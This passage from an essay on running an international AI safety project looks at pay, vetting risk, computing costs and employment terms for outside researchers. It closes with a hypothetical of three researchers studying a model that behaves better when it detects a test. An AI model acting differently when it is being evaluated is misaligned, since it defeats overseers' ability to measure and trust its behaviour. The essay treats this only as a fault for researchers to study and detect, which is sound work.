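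A high salary would persuade some researchers to move. But €500,000 a year is about four times what CERN spends on a research fellow, including pension and health insurance. Visitors to CERN in the 1970s resented a smaller pay gap. If a project paid its staff that much, its best outside researchers would probably apply for staff jobs, and universities would lose the people who train the next generation. Ho and colleagues worry that a project would drain safety researchers from companies, but universities would find it even harder to match the pay.

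Researchers with a job to return to can also give unwelcome advice more easily. Brundage's plan allows the project to slow down if safety research falls behind, and someone has to say when that has happened. An employee who recommends a pause may be putting her own job at risk. Brundage expects plenty of other work during a slowdown, such as developing useful applications, but a specialist in training frontier models might not want to do it. A visiting professor can recommend a pause and go back to her students, though the project could still withdraw her access.

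### The case against, and some replies

An employee of an AI company who joins the project might learn that a small change in training makes a model both more honest and more capable. Her company would want to know this, and she could share the idea from memory without stealing a file. CERN's rules would do little to prevent this, since they require loyalty from staff but not from users.

One option is to give company employees access only to outputs, which Ho and colleagues consider enough for developing tests. This would also let rivals test each other's models, as Brundage wants. Another option is to let employees study only their own company's models, which would protect other companies' secrets but leave the researchers judging their employer's work. I prefer the first option. Anyone who needs deeper access would take unpaid leave from their company and observe a waiting period before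 returning.

Hoos and Irgens believe CERN takes only public money in order to protect its decisions from private interests. A project that relied heavily on company employees could lose some of that protection even if no company funded it.

Pressure from researchers' own governments is a harder problem. A staff contract lets the project forbid a researcher to take outside instructions, but changing employers would not put her family beyond her government's reach, as with the physicists who left Russian institutes. Limiting what she can copy would protect the project better than a staff contract.

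Outside employment can also make a project slow. Suppose a joint experiment needs approval from ten employers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of replying within a week. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all ten reply in time is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

so about two times in three, somebody keeps the others waiting. Petropoulos and colleagues want in-house teams partly because some work needs people who stay together for a long time. Employers could also approve whole programmes in advance, as CERN does. Neither would help much in an emergency, so the project would need some staff who could drop everything else and investigate a dangerous fault.

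The number of people to vet is probably the best argument against home employment. If a project needs as much work as 100 full-time researchers would do, and each outsider gives one day a week, it has to admit 500 people. Here is what that does to security if each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious breach in a year:

| Time each person gives | People needed | Yearly chance of at least one breach |
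|---|---|---|
| Full time | 100 | 1.0% |
| Half time | 200 | 2.0% |
| One day a week | 500 | 4.9% |

The figures are based on the assumption that someone who comes one day a week is as risky as someone who comes every day. That may overstate the risk from careless people, who have fewer chances to make a mistake if they come less often, but a spy may need only one day of access. A project could reasonably require people to commit at least half their time before giving them access to training runs. People who can spare only a day a week could work through a more restricted interface.

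### When computing costs more than the researcher

CERN's users don't pay for its beams. An AI project would find it harder to be so generous, because AI researchers now use a great deal of AI themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 220 working days, that comes to

220 × $2,400 = $528,000

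A CERN research fellow costs about €122,000 a year. At recent exchange rates, the AI would cost three or four times as much, or about the same as one of the highly paid staff in Juijn and colleagues' budget.

List prices overstate what the AI costs its provider, and a project running its own models would pay only for chips, electricity and upkeep. OpenAI's researchers may also be unusually heavy users, since they have the company's best models at hand. But the figure covers only the use of AI, and a researcher who also trained large models might need much more computing.

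Current support for outside researchers looks small compared with what OpenAI's own researchers use. OpenAI offers outsiders $1,000 in credits, which its median researcher would use up in less than half a day. The Alignment Project has up to £5 million in cloud credits. Shared equally among its first 60 projects, that is about £83,000 each, enough to cover one researcher at OpenAI's median rate for roughly nine weeks.

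Five hundred outside researchers working full-time would cost $264 million a year. Twelve thousand, close to CERN's number of users, would cost about $6.3 billion, around half of what Juijn and colleagues would spend in an average year on everything, including the chips. If the 12,000 gave only a fifth of their time, the cost would still be nearly $1.3 billion.

CERN can afford to provide beams free of charge partly because thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions. An hour of computing on a frontier model, by contrast, can be used only once. Universities can take on some of the computing, as they do for ATLAS, only if the project gives them the model's weights.

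If home institutions had to pay for outside researchers' computing, those researchers would come mainly from companies and a few rich universities. If the project paid, its managers could cut off a critic's computing without dismissing her. Member governments could instead buy a fixed share of the project's computing for outsiders and let an independent panel distribute it.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose reserving at least a quarter of the project's spending on computing and staff for foundational research, including interpretability, so that quick commercial results don't crowd it out. They would also rent spare computing to companies, so without a guaranteed share of their own, outside researchers might find little left to use.

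### An illustration with three researchers

The three researchers below are imaginary, and no project has adopted these terms. They all study the same fault, which is that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

Marta is a lecturer in Warsaw who works with open-weight models. Kenji works for a non-profit institute in Tokyo and sends experiments to a secure enclave, which runs them on the project's newest model. Claire is a professor in Montreal who has taken two years' leave to work on training runs at the project's main site.

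| | Marta | Kenji | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Her university | His institute | The project, while her university keeps her post open |
| Vetting | None by the project | Identity, employer, conflicts of interest and ties to governments | Full security clearance, repeated regularly |
| Publication | Whatever she likes | After a delay of up to 90 days, with agreed kinds of secret removed | Only what an independent panel approves |
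| Who pays for computing | Her university and a national grant | Member governments, through the outsiders' share | The project |
| Assumed computing per working day | $240 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Computing per year | $52,800 | $264,000 | $528,000 |

Marta trains a probe that detects when an open-weight model has recognised that it is being tested. She publishes the method the same month, and anyone can check it, but she can't tell whether it works on the project's model.

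Kenji adapts the probe and sends it to the enclave. He never sees the weights or raw activations, but he learns how often the probe gives the right answer. The probe works on most tests but fails on one group. He would like to know how that group differs, but the answer may lie in the training data, which he can't see.

Claire can inspect the training data. She finds that it contains many similar tests, so she removes them for a small training run and checks whether the fault disappears. If it does, the panel might let her publish the finding but not the data or the details of the run. Marta could then try the same change on an open-weight model to see whether the explanation holds there too.

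Claire's terms differ most from those of a CERN user. She could have kept her university salary, as CERN's users do, but the project would then have less authority over someone who could change an expensive training run. Petropoulos and colleagues would probably want her in-house too. Her guaranteed return to Montreal preserves some independence, but less than Kenji has, and she is the one most likely to see something the project's managers would rather keep quiet.

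The terms would depend on who employed the researchers. If Kenji worked for a rival AI company, the project might still admit him, because the enclave returns only summaries. If Claire came from the same company, the project would have to decide whether two years of her work justified the risk of what she might remember when she went back.
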